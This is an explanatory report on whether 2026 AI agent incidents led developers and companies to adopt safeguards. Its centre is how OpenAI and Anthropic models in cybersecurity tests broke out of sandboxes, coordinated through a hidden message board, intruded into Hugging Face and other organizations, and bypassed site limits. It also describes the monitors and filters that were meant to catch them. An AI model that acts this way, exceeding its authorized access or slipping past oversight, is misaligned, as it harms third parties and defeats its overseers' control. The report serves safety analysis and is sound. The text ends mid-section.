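# Do publicized AI agent failures lead organizations to adopt safeguards?

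## What would show that an organization learned from an AI agent failure?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, web browsers or company databases. A developer, meaning a company that trains AI models or builds agent products, might sell an agent that answers customers' emails and issues refunds. A deploying company would then connect that agent to its mail server and payment system. During 2025 and 2026, some agents deleted company data or acted outside their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

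Publicity about AI agent failures might make organizations safer by prompting those that read about them to protect themselves. Or the affected organization might only repair what broke, while others change nothing. Press releases may not show which happened, because a company can issue much the same one whether it has rebuilt its controls or changed nothing important.

### How an error becomes an incident

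An incident is an event in which an agent causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorized. This includes many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a narrower definition that requires direct or indirect harm.

An agent's mistake becomes an incident mostly because of the access the agent has. The language model at the core of an agent only produces text. The agent can affect other systems because someone has connected that text to tools and supplied credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that those systems accept as proof of permission). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level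 of risk". In one of its examples, an agent installs patches, the updates that remove known software flaws, on company devices and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

An agent can cause harm without anyone intending it. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, points out that errors can also compound, because an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. An agent that misreads its task can cause an outage if it has write access to a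 live database, whereas with read-only access it would produce a wrong report.

### The main safeguards

A safeguard, or control, is any measure that limits what an agent can do, or that detects and stops harmful actions. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, a calendar agent should see only the meetings of the person who asked. Least privilege is hard to set when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take. NIST, the US standards agency, lists how to do so as an open question in its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

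A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting outside systems. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping the sandbox. Bhushan attributes this to a failure of least privilege rather than isolation, because the agents could do more than anyone had intended.

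Human approval means that the agent pauses before certain actions until a person agrees. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend it where errors could do serious harm, such as in system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. But approval is hard to maintain as the number of agents grows. According to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), companies will soon run thousands of agents, and specialists do not always recommend a human check at that scale.

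Monitoring means watching an agent's actions as they happen, so that a person or an automatic rule can raise an alarm. Logs, the record that remains afterwards, matter for learning as well as for security. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools to establish why an incident happened. Without them, a company may be unable to tell whether its agent misunderstood an instruction or obeyed a malicious one hidden in a web page, and these problems need different remedies. The last group of safeguards is for when something goes wrong anyway. Operators need a way to stop an agent mid-task and a way to undo what it has done. The simplest way to undo its actions is to restore an ordinary backup.

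### Local fix or general safeguard

Suppose two companies each use an agent to tidy up customer records, and each agent deletes the live database. The first company restores the previous night's backup and blocks the command that deleted the database. The second also restores its backup, but it removes every agent's write access to live data as well. Its agents now work on a copy, and a person reviews their changes before they reach the live database.

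The first company has made a local fix, which repairs the particular fault behind one incident where it occurred. It will not lose its database that way again, but its agent can still empty the same tables row by row or overwrite them with nonsense. The second company has adopted a general safeguard, which would prevent or limit a whole class of incidents, including some that nobody has seen yet. However, its agents now work more slowly and people must spend time on reviews. These drawbacks are a large part of why a local fix is tempting, and sometimes it is a reasonable choice. If the agent handles data that nobody would miss, a blocked command and a backup may be enough.

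Safety researchers made the same distinction long before AI agents existed. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia of workplace safety from the EU's safety and health agency, gives the example of a defective valve that caused an accident. Replacing it with a working valve of the same model is "single-loop" learning. In "double-loop" learning, the organization also questions the assumptions behind its practice, so it might switch to a more suitable type of valve.

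Some evidence suggests that people tend to fix the immediate problem without addressing its cause. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which were chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses ran into 166 problems, such as missing supplies or broken equipment. In 93% of cases, they did what it took to continue caring for the patient and nothing more. For example, a nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which solved the problem for that night but moved the shortage to that unit. Only 7% of responses addressed causes, even counting those that merely called attention to the problem.

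These were everyday annoyances, and a deleted database gets far more attention from management, so the 93% figure doesn't predict how organizations will respond to AI agent failures. The mechanism behind it seems more likely to apply to AI agents. A successful workaround removes the pressure to investigate further and keeps the problem hidden from the people who could fix its cause.

### Five steps of response

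Learning can stop at the affected organization or go well beyond it. Five steps cover the range, shown here with the invented database case.

| Step | In the database case | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The affected organization repairs the fault | It restores the backup and blocks the command | The same action now fails |
| 2. It adopts a general safeguard | It removes all agents' write access to live data | Permission records for every agent, not only the one that failed |
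| 3. Other organizations check their own systems | They list which of their agents can write to live data | A dated review with findings |
| 4. Other organizations adopt the safeguard | They remove that access too | Permission records before and after |
| 5. A standard covers the sector | A regulator, standards body or industry group makes the restriction a norm | A published rule, and audits against it |

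In steps 3 and 4, an organization responds to a failure at another organization by examining its own practice or changing it. Examining it doesn't always lead to change. A company can review its agents, find a dozen with write access to live data, and leave that access in place because the teams that use the agents object.

Outsiders may learn better or worse from a failure than the organization that had it. According to OSHwiki, an organization has little time to weigh solutions right after its own incident and may settle for a poor one, while others can take their time comparing the failure with their own systems. But outsiders have less reason to spend money on safeguards, and they usually have less information about the failure. Public incident records rely mostly on public information, as Ezell and colleagues note, so they leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning,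 which might show how it went wrong.

Public statements are weak evidence for any of the steps. Organizational theorists distinguish the practices an organization professes from those it follows, and a new policy on AI agents is evidence only of what it professes until someone checks what the agents are permitted to do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, and found only five official, proactive responses from the developers or deployers involved. In those responses, the organizations expressed an intention to learn but did not explain what they would do differently. Most of the entries concern older kinds of AI. The database will also miss changes that companies make quietly, so a lack of public response does not prove that nothing changed.

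### What to measure

An organization's response to a failure can be measured by its speed, reach and breadth. Speed is the time from when the failure becomes public to when a safeguard is working. For the affected organization, the clock could start at the incident itself, but this can be awkward to apply when the incident isn't noticed right away. TechTarget reported that one of the intrusions by Anthropic's models that the company disclosed in July 2026 had gone unnoticed for months. Reach is the share of organizations that adopt the safeguard and, within each one, the share of agents it covers. Breadth is the range of failures the safeguard would prevent or limit. Removing an agent's write access, for example, scores much higher on breadth than blocking one command.

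Duration measures whether the safeguard is still in force a year or two later. A company that bans all agents the day after an alarming headline, then restores them a month later with their old permissions, would score very well on the other three measures but fail this one. Safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to drop them, as teams ask for exceptions and nobody reviews the access they were given.

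Data on this are thin. The closest thing to a baseline for agent products is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Sandboxing or similar isolation was documented for 9 of the 30, and a way to pause or stop the agent for 20. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user hit a usage limit. A second round using the same method would show whether these numbers had changed, although a rise could also mean that developers had started to document safeguards they already had. The results can't be reliably compared with the 2024 edition, because the team substantially changed its selection criteria after that edition. The index also describes products, not how carefully companies set them up when deploying them.

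Evidence about deploying companies usually comes from surveys, but even a good survey can't show change if it was run only once. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off and that 49% can audit every agent action. The 70% could be a sharp improvement on the year before or a sharp decline. Finding out which would require earlier answers to the same question from a similar group of companies.

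If organizations learned, failures should become rarer, but incident counts depend heavily on who is looking and what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that official definitions differ. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, while the EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has occurred. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and no widely used system tracks near misses with AI. Detection is patchy too. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

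A company that installs good monitoring after an agent failure will probably record more incidents, so a simple count will make it seem to have got worse. O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, mentions reports that the agent-related breaches under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic may number in the tens of thousands. That figure may reflect more failures, more searching or both. It is safer to measure the safeguards themselves, and to compare incident counts only where detection stayed about the same.

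### Why cause is hard to prove

Even if good data existed and showed that more companies required human approval for deletions in December 2026 than in June, the July break-in at Hugging Face would be only one of several possible explanations. Adoption may have been rising anyway. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on agents on May 1, more than two months before the incident became public, and NIST's paper came out even earlier. New models and product versions also arrive every few months, and a company can gain a safeguard by installing an update with stricter default settings. Laws change too. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents.

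Vendors' sales campaigns are a rival explanation for why an organization adopts safeguards after an incident, because vendors would be selling security products anyway. But a sales pitch can also use the incident. O'Flaherty quotes the chief executive of an AI security firm, who asked on LinkedIn whether companies would notice if a coding agent they had left running began to hack Hugging Face. If that pitch persuades a customer, the incident is partly responsible, and no statistical method can cleanly separate its effect from that of the sales campaign.

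A good comparison can still rule out a lot. It needs measurements from before and after the news, and it needs a second group of companies that the news affected less. Economists call the method difference-in-differences:

effect of the news = (change in the more exposed group) − (change in the less exposed group)

Suppose the share of companies requiring approval for deletions rises from 40% to 60% among those whose agents resemble the one that failed, and from 35% to 50% among the rest. The first group gains 20 percentage points, but it probably would have gained 15 of them without the incident, which leaves 5 attributable to the news. Surveying only the first group would make the incident's effect look four times as large.

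The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the incident. With several rounds of earlier data, researchers can check whether they were doing so beforehand. Choosing the groups is harder. Companies that suffered an incident are a poor match for companies that did not, since they may run more agents or be better at noticing trouble. Almost every company that uses agents must also have heard about an event as widely reported as the Hugging Face break-in. If the less exposed group reacted too, subtracting its change hides part of the effect. Smaller incidents may therefore provide better evidence about cause than famous ones. When an agent product fails and only its own customers hear of it, the customers of a rival product with the same weakness make a reasonable comparison group.

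## What did AI developers change after their agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what their agents had done, when staff noticed and what the companies changed. There is no good comparison group for the Hugging Face break-in, but the dates around it are unusually clear, which helps to separate changes that followed the news from changes that were already under way.

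Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent attacks practice systems so that the developer can learn how dangerous a model could be before releasing it. The developer switches off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do without them, so the isolation of the test environment becomes the main protection.

### OpenAI's repair of July 5

OpenAI's staff had warnings well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone passed notes to one another. The team also saw unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using such a board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI described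 both episodes in its August 26 technical report.

Late on July 4, heavy use by agents knocked out the internal service that supplied them with software packages. Staff opened a security incident the next day. Over two days they took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator rights and put a rebuilt service in place. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

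On July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw and set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's staff began to uncover this only after another alert on July 19, and they linked it to Hugging Face on July 20.

This is the clearest local fix on record for an AI agent, and the work was competent. Staff applied the principle of least privilege and stopped giving new research workloads a shared credential. After the rebuild, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But the fix mostly addressed routes agents had already used. The rebuilt service still gave them a path to the internet, and OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these evaluations. The agents also went back to the kind of task that had led them to look for a way out. OpenAI later found that none of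 its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified a board eight days earlier, but that information had not reached the people who chose the repair. Another reason nobody looked further may be that restoring the service eased the pressure to investigate, much as borrowing linen did for the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed.

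OpenAI also tested whether a general safeguard would have worked. It estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to spot these behaviors after studying the incident. Still, an earlier version already covered many of the company's training runs and most internal use of coding agents. Extending it to evaluations would have taken more computing power but no new technology.

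### Broader measures in July and August

OpenAI's next response went much further. On July 20 it blocked the evaluation from running, cut off outbound network access for workloads in that research environment and removed the package service from it. The next day it disclosed its involvement and said its strict new controls would slow research (OpenAI, 2026). By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the activity.

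OpenAI announced more lasting changes on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also designed new network controls so that one compromised workload or service could not open a path to the internet by itself. Finally, it required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations.

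The monitoring works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, meaning each word or piece of a word, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot.

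The 30-minute rule reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Now a run that triggers a severe alert should stop unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. Staff don't have to understand what an agent is doing before they pause it, so the rule can address many more problems than a repair to one service could. But it works only if the monitor raises the alert and people carry out the pause. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

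The break-in's role in these changes is harder to establish because OpenAI had another reason to act. On August 7, it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On August 26, it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities.

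The shutdowns of July 20 to 25 came before the finding about Astra and were clearly a response to the break-in. The requirement to monitor all of Astra's tool use, including outside training and evaluations, followed from the finding. Most of the other August measures were responses to both. Astra would probably have made many of the same controls necessary eventually, and the break-in probably led to their earlier adoption.

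OpenAI also expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a test built from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, with tempting targets placed around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to access those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood. Many of its training methods had been in development well before July, so the break-in can't account for all of the improvement.

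### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic's response is strong evidence that one developer's failure can lead another to check its own systems. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing its evaluation transcripts. By July 24 it had found three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

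Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, and the timing is consistent with that. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to credit a rival if something else had prompted it.

Anthropic's models reached the internet through an open connection in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had exploited software flaws to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic found its three incidents by checking whether its agents had reached the internet from any environment that should have been sealed. It would have missed all three if it had checked only for the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. Other organizations could learn more from an incident by asking a similarly broad question than by checking whether they have the same fault.

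Even so, the first search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the problem was three months older than the July account suggested. Anthropic reported in September that it had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

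Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Closing the internet connection would be a sufficient safeguard if the models had simply been misinformed, but a reckless model could cause harm wherever it has access. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time, which is still too often to rely on the model alone.

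### Anthropic's August measures and its conditions for evaluators

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a classifier the company had built, an automatic filter that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the filter flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a similar filter for them.

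Anthropic made one change in response to a failure it had not had. It wrote that OpenAI's account of models escaping a sealed sandbox had made clear that Anthropic should harden the sandbox itself. The company moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and had its own pre-release models look for ways to escape.

The incidents had happened in outside evaluators' environments, so internal changes could not be enough. Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

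- By default, run cybersecurity evaluations in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, have the model try to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
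- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and end any run that goes out of scope.

These safeguards are general. Confirming that tasks have solutions, for instance, doesn't require knowing which software flaw an agent might find, and it would have removed a pressure that helped drive OpenAI's agents onto the message board. Requiring several protections together also makes sense, because any one of them can fail. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, the live blocking filter caught them reliably. A separate monitor that reviews reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation.

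In early April 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began an effort that temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It was worried about how capable its models had become and how widely its own staff were using agents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* mentions the move alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, but it should not be counted as a response to them because it started before the disclosure and for other reasons.

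Anthropic's broad April effort included setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, but the company acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially outside evaluations. Similarly, OpenAI monitored many training runs but not the tests that led to the break-in. In July, both companies already had useful general safeguards but had not applied them where agents were running with the fewest restrictions.

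### Why the October incidents fell outside the summer measures

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more incidents, which it had found during the review that began in July. The agents' tasks involved finding information online. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, among other things, they exploited software flaws, got into databases without paying the fees and used link-shortening services to get information past restrictions. One sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Some of the affected websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged these incidents much less serious than the earlier ones.

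Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The restriction is to last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

This seems to have taken until October largely because the August measures were limited in scope. In August, Anthropic had made isolation from the internet the default for cybersecurity evaluations, but an agent with a research task needs the web. The August filter checked for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. An agent that has permission to browse and then submits a false report might do neither. Anthropic also said in October that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

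Timing could also be part of the answer. Сизов does not date the individual actions, so some or all of them may have happened before the August measures took effect. If so, they show that Anthropic had left live internet access in place for a whole category of tests after learning what its agents could do with it in another category, but not that the August measures failed.

The August measures covered many possible failures in cybersecurity tests but far fewer in ordinary web research. The October restriction is broader, but it covers only evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the behavior also occurred in internal use. For internal use outside evaluations, Anthropic has to rely on safeguards such as monitoring, which it had extended in August and was improving again in October, according to WTAG's *Anthropic Halts Internet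 Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

The restriction may also be hard to maintain, because developers want to know how agents behave on the real web before customers use them there. A sealed environment can only imitate the web. If Anthropic restores access, it will be useful to know what safeguards it added beforehand.

### Other developers and testers

In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organization's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's environment, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article posted on the congressman's website. The stated cause closely resembles Anthropic's. This suggests that outside testing was a weak point across companies, since at least two developers relied on isolation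 that an evaluator had not set up correctly. It is unclear what Meta changed afterwards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. This appears to be the same 122-run challenge that Bhushan described. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute responded by starting to build network controls that restrict when agents can go online and to introduce real-time monitoring that detects and blocks malicious activity. These are general safeguards, but the institute had not finished putting them in place in early August.

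It is much less clear what Google, xAI and the Chinese developers changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) refers to recent cyber incidents at "every major AI lab", though that phrase may not be meant to include Chinese developers. It also mentions a joint letter from the leading companies, *Pacing the Frontier*. But neither a reported incident nor a signature shows whether a company changed its test environments or searched its old transcripts as Anthropic did. These developers may have made substantial changes without publicizing them, or none at all.

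### Resumed work and the lack of outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic have restarted most of what they paused. OpenAI resumed its large training run on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. By August 31, Anthropic had resumed its cybersecurity evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning. The companies had paused the work to add safeguards, so resuming it is not evidence that they failed to learn. But outsiders have little basis for judging whether the safeguards were ready. OpenAI restarted its run based on its own assessment that the new requirements were in place. Its internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board had reviewed the wider remediation effort.

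The largest independent investigation can't establish whether OpenAI's new controls work. On August 26, METR (2026) and the research organization Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behavior. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period starts just after the July 5 repair. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remediation were out of scope. The investigators took no payment and obtained a large set of transcripts, so their account of the attack deserves considerable weight. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was a paid adviser.

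Anthropic has agreed to a broader review by METR, which may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

The companies' accounts are most believable where they are embarrassing. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that staff let the June run continue, as did Anthropic by admitting that its first search missed an incident. Their descriptions of the remedies call for more caution, because OpenAI's list of "Changes made" includes two it had not completed, a company-wide tool for halting evaluations and rules for escalating concerns.

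Public statements can also obscure changes that companies have made. On August 19, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training after the July incidents. Until then, anyone relying only on public statements would have concluded that Anthropic had seen no need to pause.

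Both companies paused under pressure in 2026, but it is uncertain whether either would do so again. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic retreated from a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models are reaching the thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The new version could be stricter or looser.

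### The five steps for each developer

The table applies the five steps from the previous section to each organization. A company can reach steps 3 and 4 without completing the first two.

| Organization | Step 1: repaired its own fault | Step 2: adopted a general safeguard | Steps 3 and 4: checked or changed its practice after another's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, on July 5, but the behavior returned within days | Yes, from July 20, with some measures unfinished in late August | Unclear |
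| Anthropic | Yes, after stopping its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 | Yes, for cybersecurity tests in August, with a wider internet restriction in October | Yes, both: it reviewed its transcripts and then hardened its sandboxes |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | In progress in early August | Unclear |
| Google, xAI and Chinese developers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

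Anthropic is the only developer here with good evidence for step 4, and that evidence is mixed. Anthropic had already had its own incidents when it hardened its sandboxes, so it had more reason to act than a company that had only read about OpenAI. The review is clearer evidence because Anthropic started it before it knew it had a problem.

None of these changes is a standard for the whole sector (step 5). Anthropic's conditions for evaluators come closest, because they apply to organizations that may never have had an incident, and an evaluator that improves its sandbox for Anthropic could also use it to test other developers' models. But the conditions cover only tests of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has not explained how it will check that evaluators comply. It plans to refine the conditions with its partners and to write companion practices for organizations that use Mythos 5 without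 cyber safeguards, which would extend the approach beyond evaluations.

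## Have companies that use AI agents tightened their controls?

Most companies that use AI agents only read about the July break-in, which didn't involve their own agents. If they added safeguards because of it, they would be learning from others.

The most direct evidence that this happened comes from banking. According to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on November 23, several large and mid-sized US banks are restricting their own agents in reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Several banks first set up internal teams to examine their systems. Unnamed sources described the changes:

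- Four sources said that banks are limiting what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity.
- Two said that banks are separating agents more firmly from other technology and bringing them into existing programs for managing identities and access.
- Two said that banks are restricting agents' credentials and activities, and keeping test environments away from the systems that run day-to-day banking.
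- One said that banks are limiting how long an agent can keep working, keeping passwords and records out of its reach, and planning how to carry on if they have to shut an agent down.

These are general safeguards. The banks could not have copied OpenAI's July 5 repair, because they did not run the affected service. They seem to have asked what their own agents could reach, much as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts. One source also said the incident made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest AI models.

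The account relies on a few people, and for some of the measures on one person, who may know only one bank. "Several" banks could also be a small share of the industry. Banks are heavily supervised and already had access-management programs that they could extend to agents. A furniture retailer may have neither, so the banks' response probably overstates what companies that use agents have done in general.

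Banks were also already blocking third-party agents from customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes this effort at JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and others. It should not count as a response to the break-in, because it was already under way and addresses a separate problem, without limiting what a bank's own agents can do.

### VentureBeat's surveys in July and August

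VentureBeat, a technology news site, regularly surveys people at companies with at least 100 employees. Among other things, it asks whether their organization would let an agent change code or systems in production (the live systems that customers and staff depend on) without human review, relying only on automated test results to decide whether the change goes ahead.

In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organizations that deploy agents said they already let agents make some production changes without human approval or were building toward it within a year, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). In August, the share fell to 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. August was the first full month after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21.

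A two-proportion test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked at organizations that deploy no agents, which leaves about 118. The July survey had 108 respondents in all, according to a news briefing by Renascence. If 84% of their organizations deployed agents, as in August, the July group was about 91. The test statistic is:

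z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the July and August shares, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the share in both groups combined:

p = (0.75 × 91 + 0.56 × 118) / 209 ≈ 0.64

z ≈ 0.19 / 0.067 ≈ 2.8

If nothing had changed between July and August, random samples would show a gap at least this large about 0.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 6 to 32 percentage points. There is even stronger evidence of a rise in the share expecting to keep human approval (z ≈ 3.4). The significance of the fall depends little on the guess about how many of the 108 July respondents worked at organizations that deploy agents. It would still pass the usual 5% threshold if only 33 did.

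But the test assumes that both surveys drew random samples from the same population, and they didn't. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its readers and panel members, who chose to take part. People alarmed by the July news may have been more willing to answer questions about agent reliability in August. The proportion of respondents who were final decision-makers on AI purchases also rose, from 44% in July to 53% in August. Plumb points out that the share fell within this group as well, from 88% to 61%, so the change in seniority can't be the whole explanation.

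More worryingly, the share of companies in the same surveys using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, and it would be odd for so many to start in the weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The August respondents probably differed from the July ones in ways that VentureBeat did not measure. If so, some of the fall from 75% to 56% may reflect that difference rather than companies changing their minds.

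The June survey allows a partial check because VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives shares of all 157 respondents, which can be compared with the August figures for all 140.

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| **Organizations that deploy agents** | | | |
| Allow unreviewed changes or are building toward them | – | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | – | 20% | 42% |
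| **All respondents** | | | |
| Already allow unreviewed changes | 34% | – | 27% |
| Are building toward them | 33% | – | 20% |
| Rule them out for the foreseeable future | 22% | – | 35% |

Among all respondents, the share that allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them fell from 66% in June to 47% in August. Both sample sizes are known, and the drop is again probably too large to be due to chance (z ≈ 3.3). Respondents in August were therefore more cautious than those in June or July, which makes it less likely that the July respondents just happened to be unusually bold.

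### Fewer plans to remove human approval

The June figures also suggest that companies changed their plans more than their practice. The share that already allowed unreviewed changes fell by 7 points, which could easily be chance, while the share working toward allowing them fell by 13 points. If these figures reflect real changes, companies that changed course in August typically dropped or postponed a plan to remove a safeguard rather than adding one.

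That would help to explain why spending priorities hardly moved. VentureBeat asked which single investment in reliability or evaluation would grow most over the next year:

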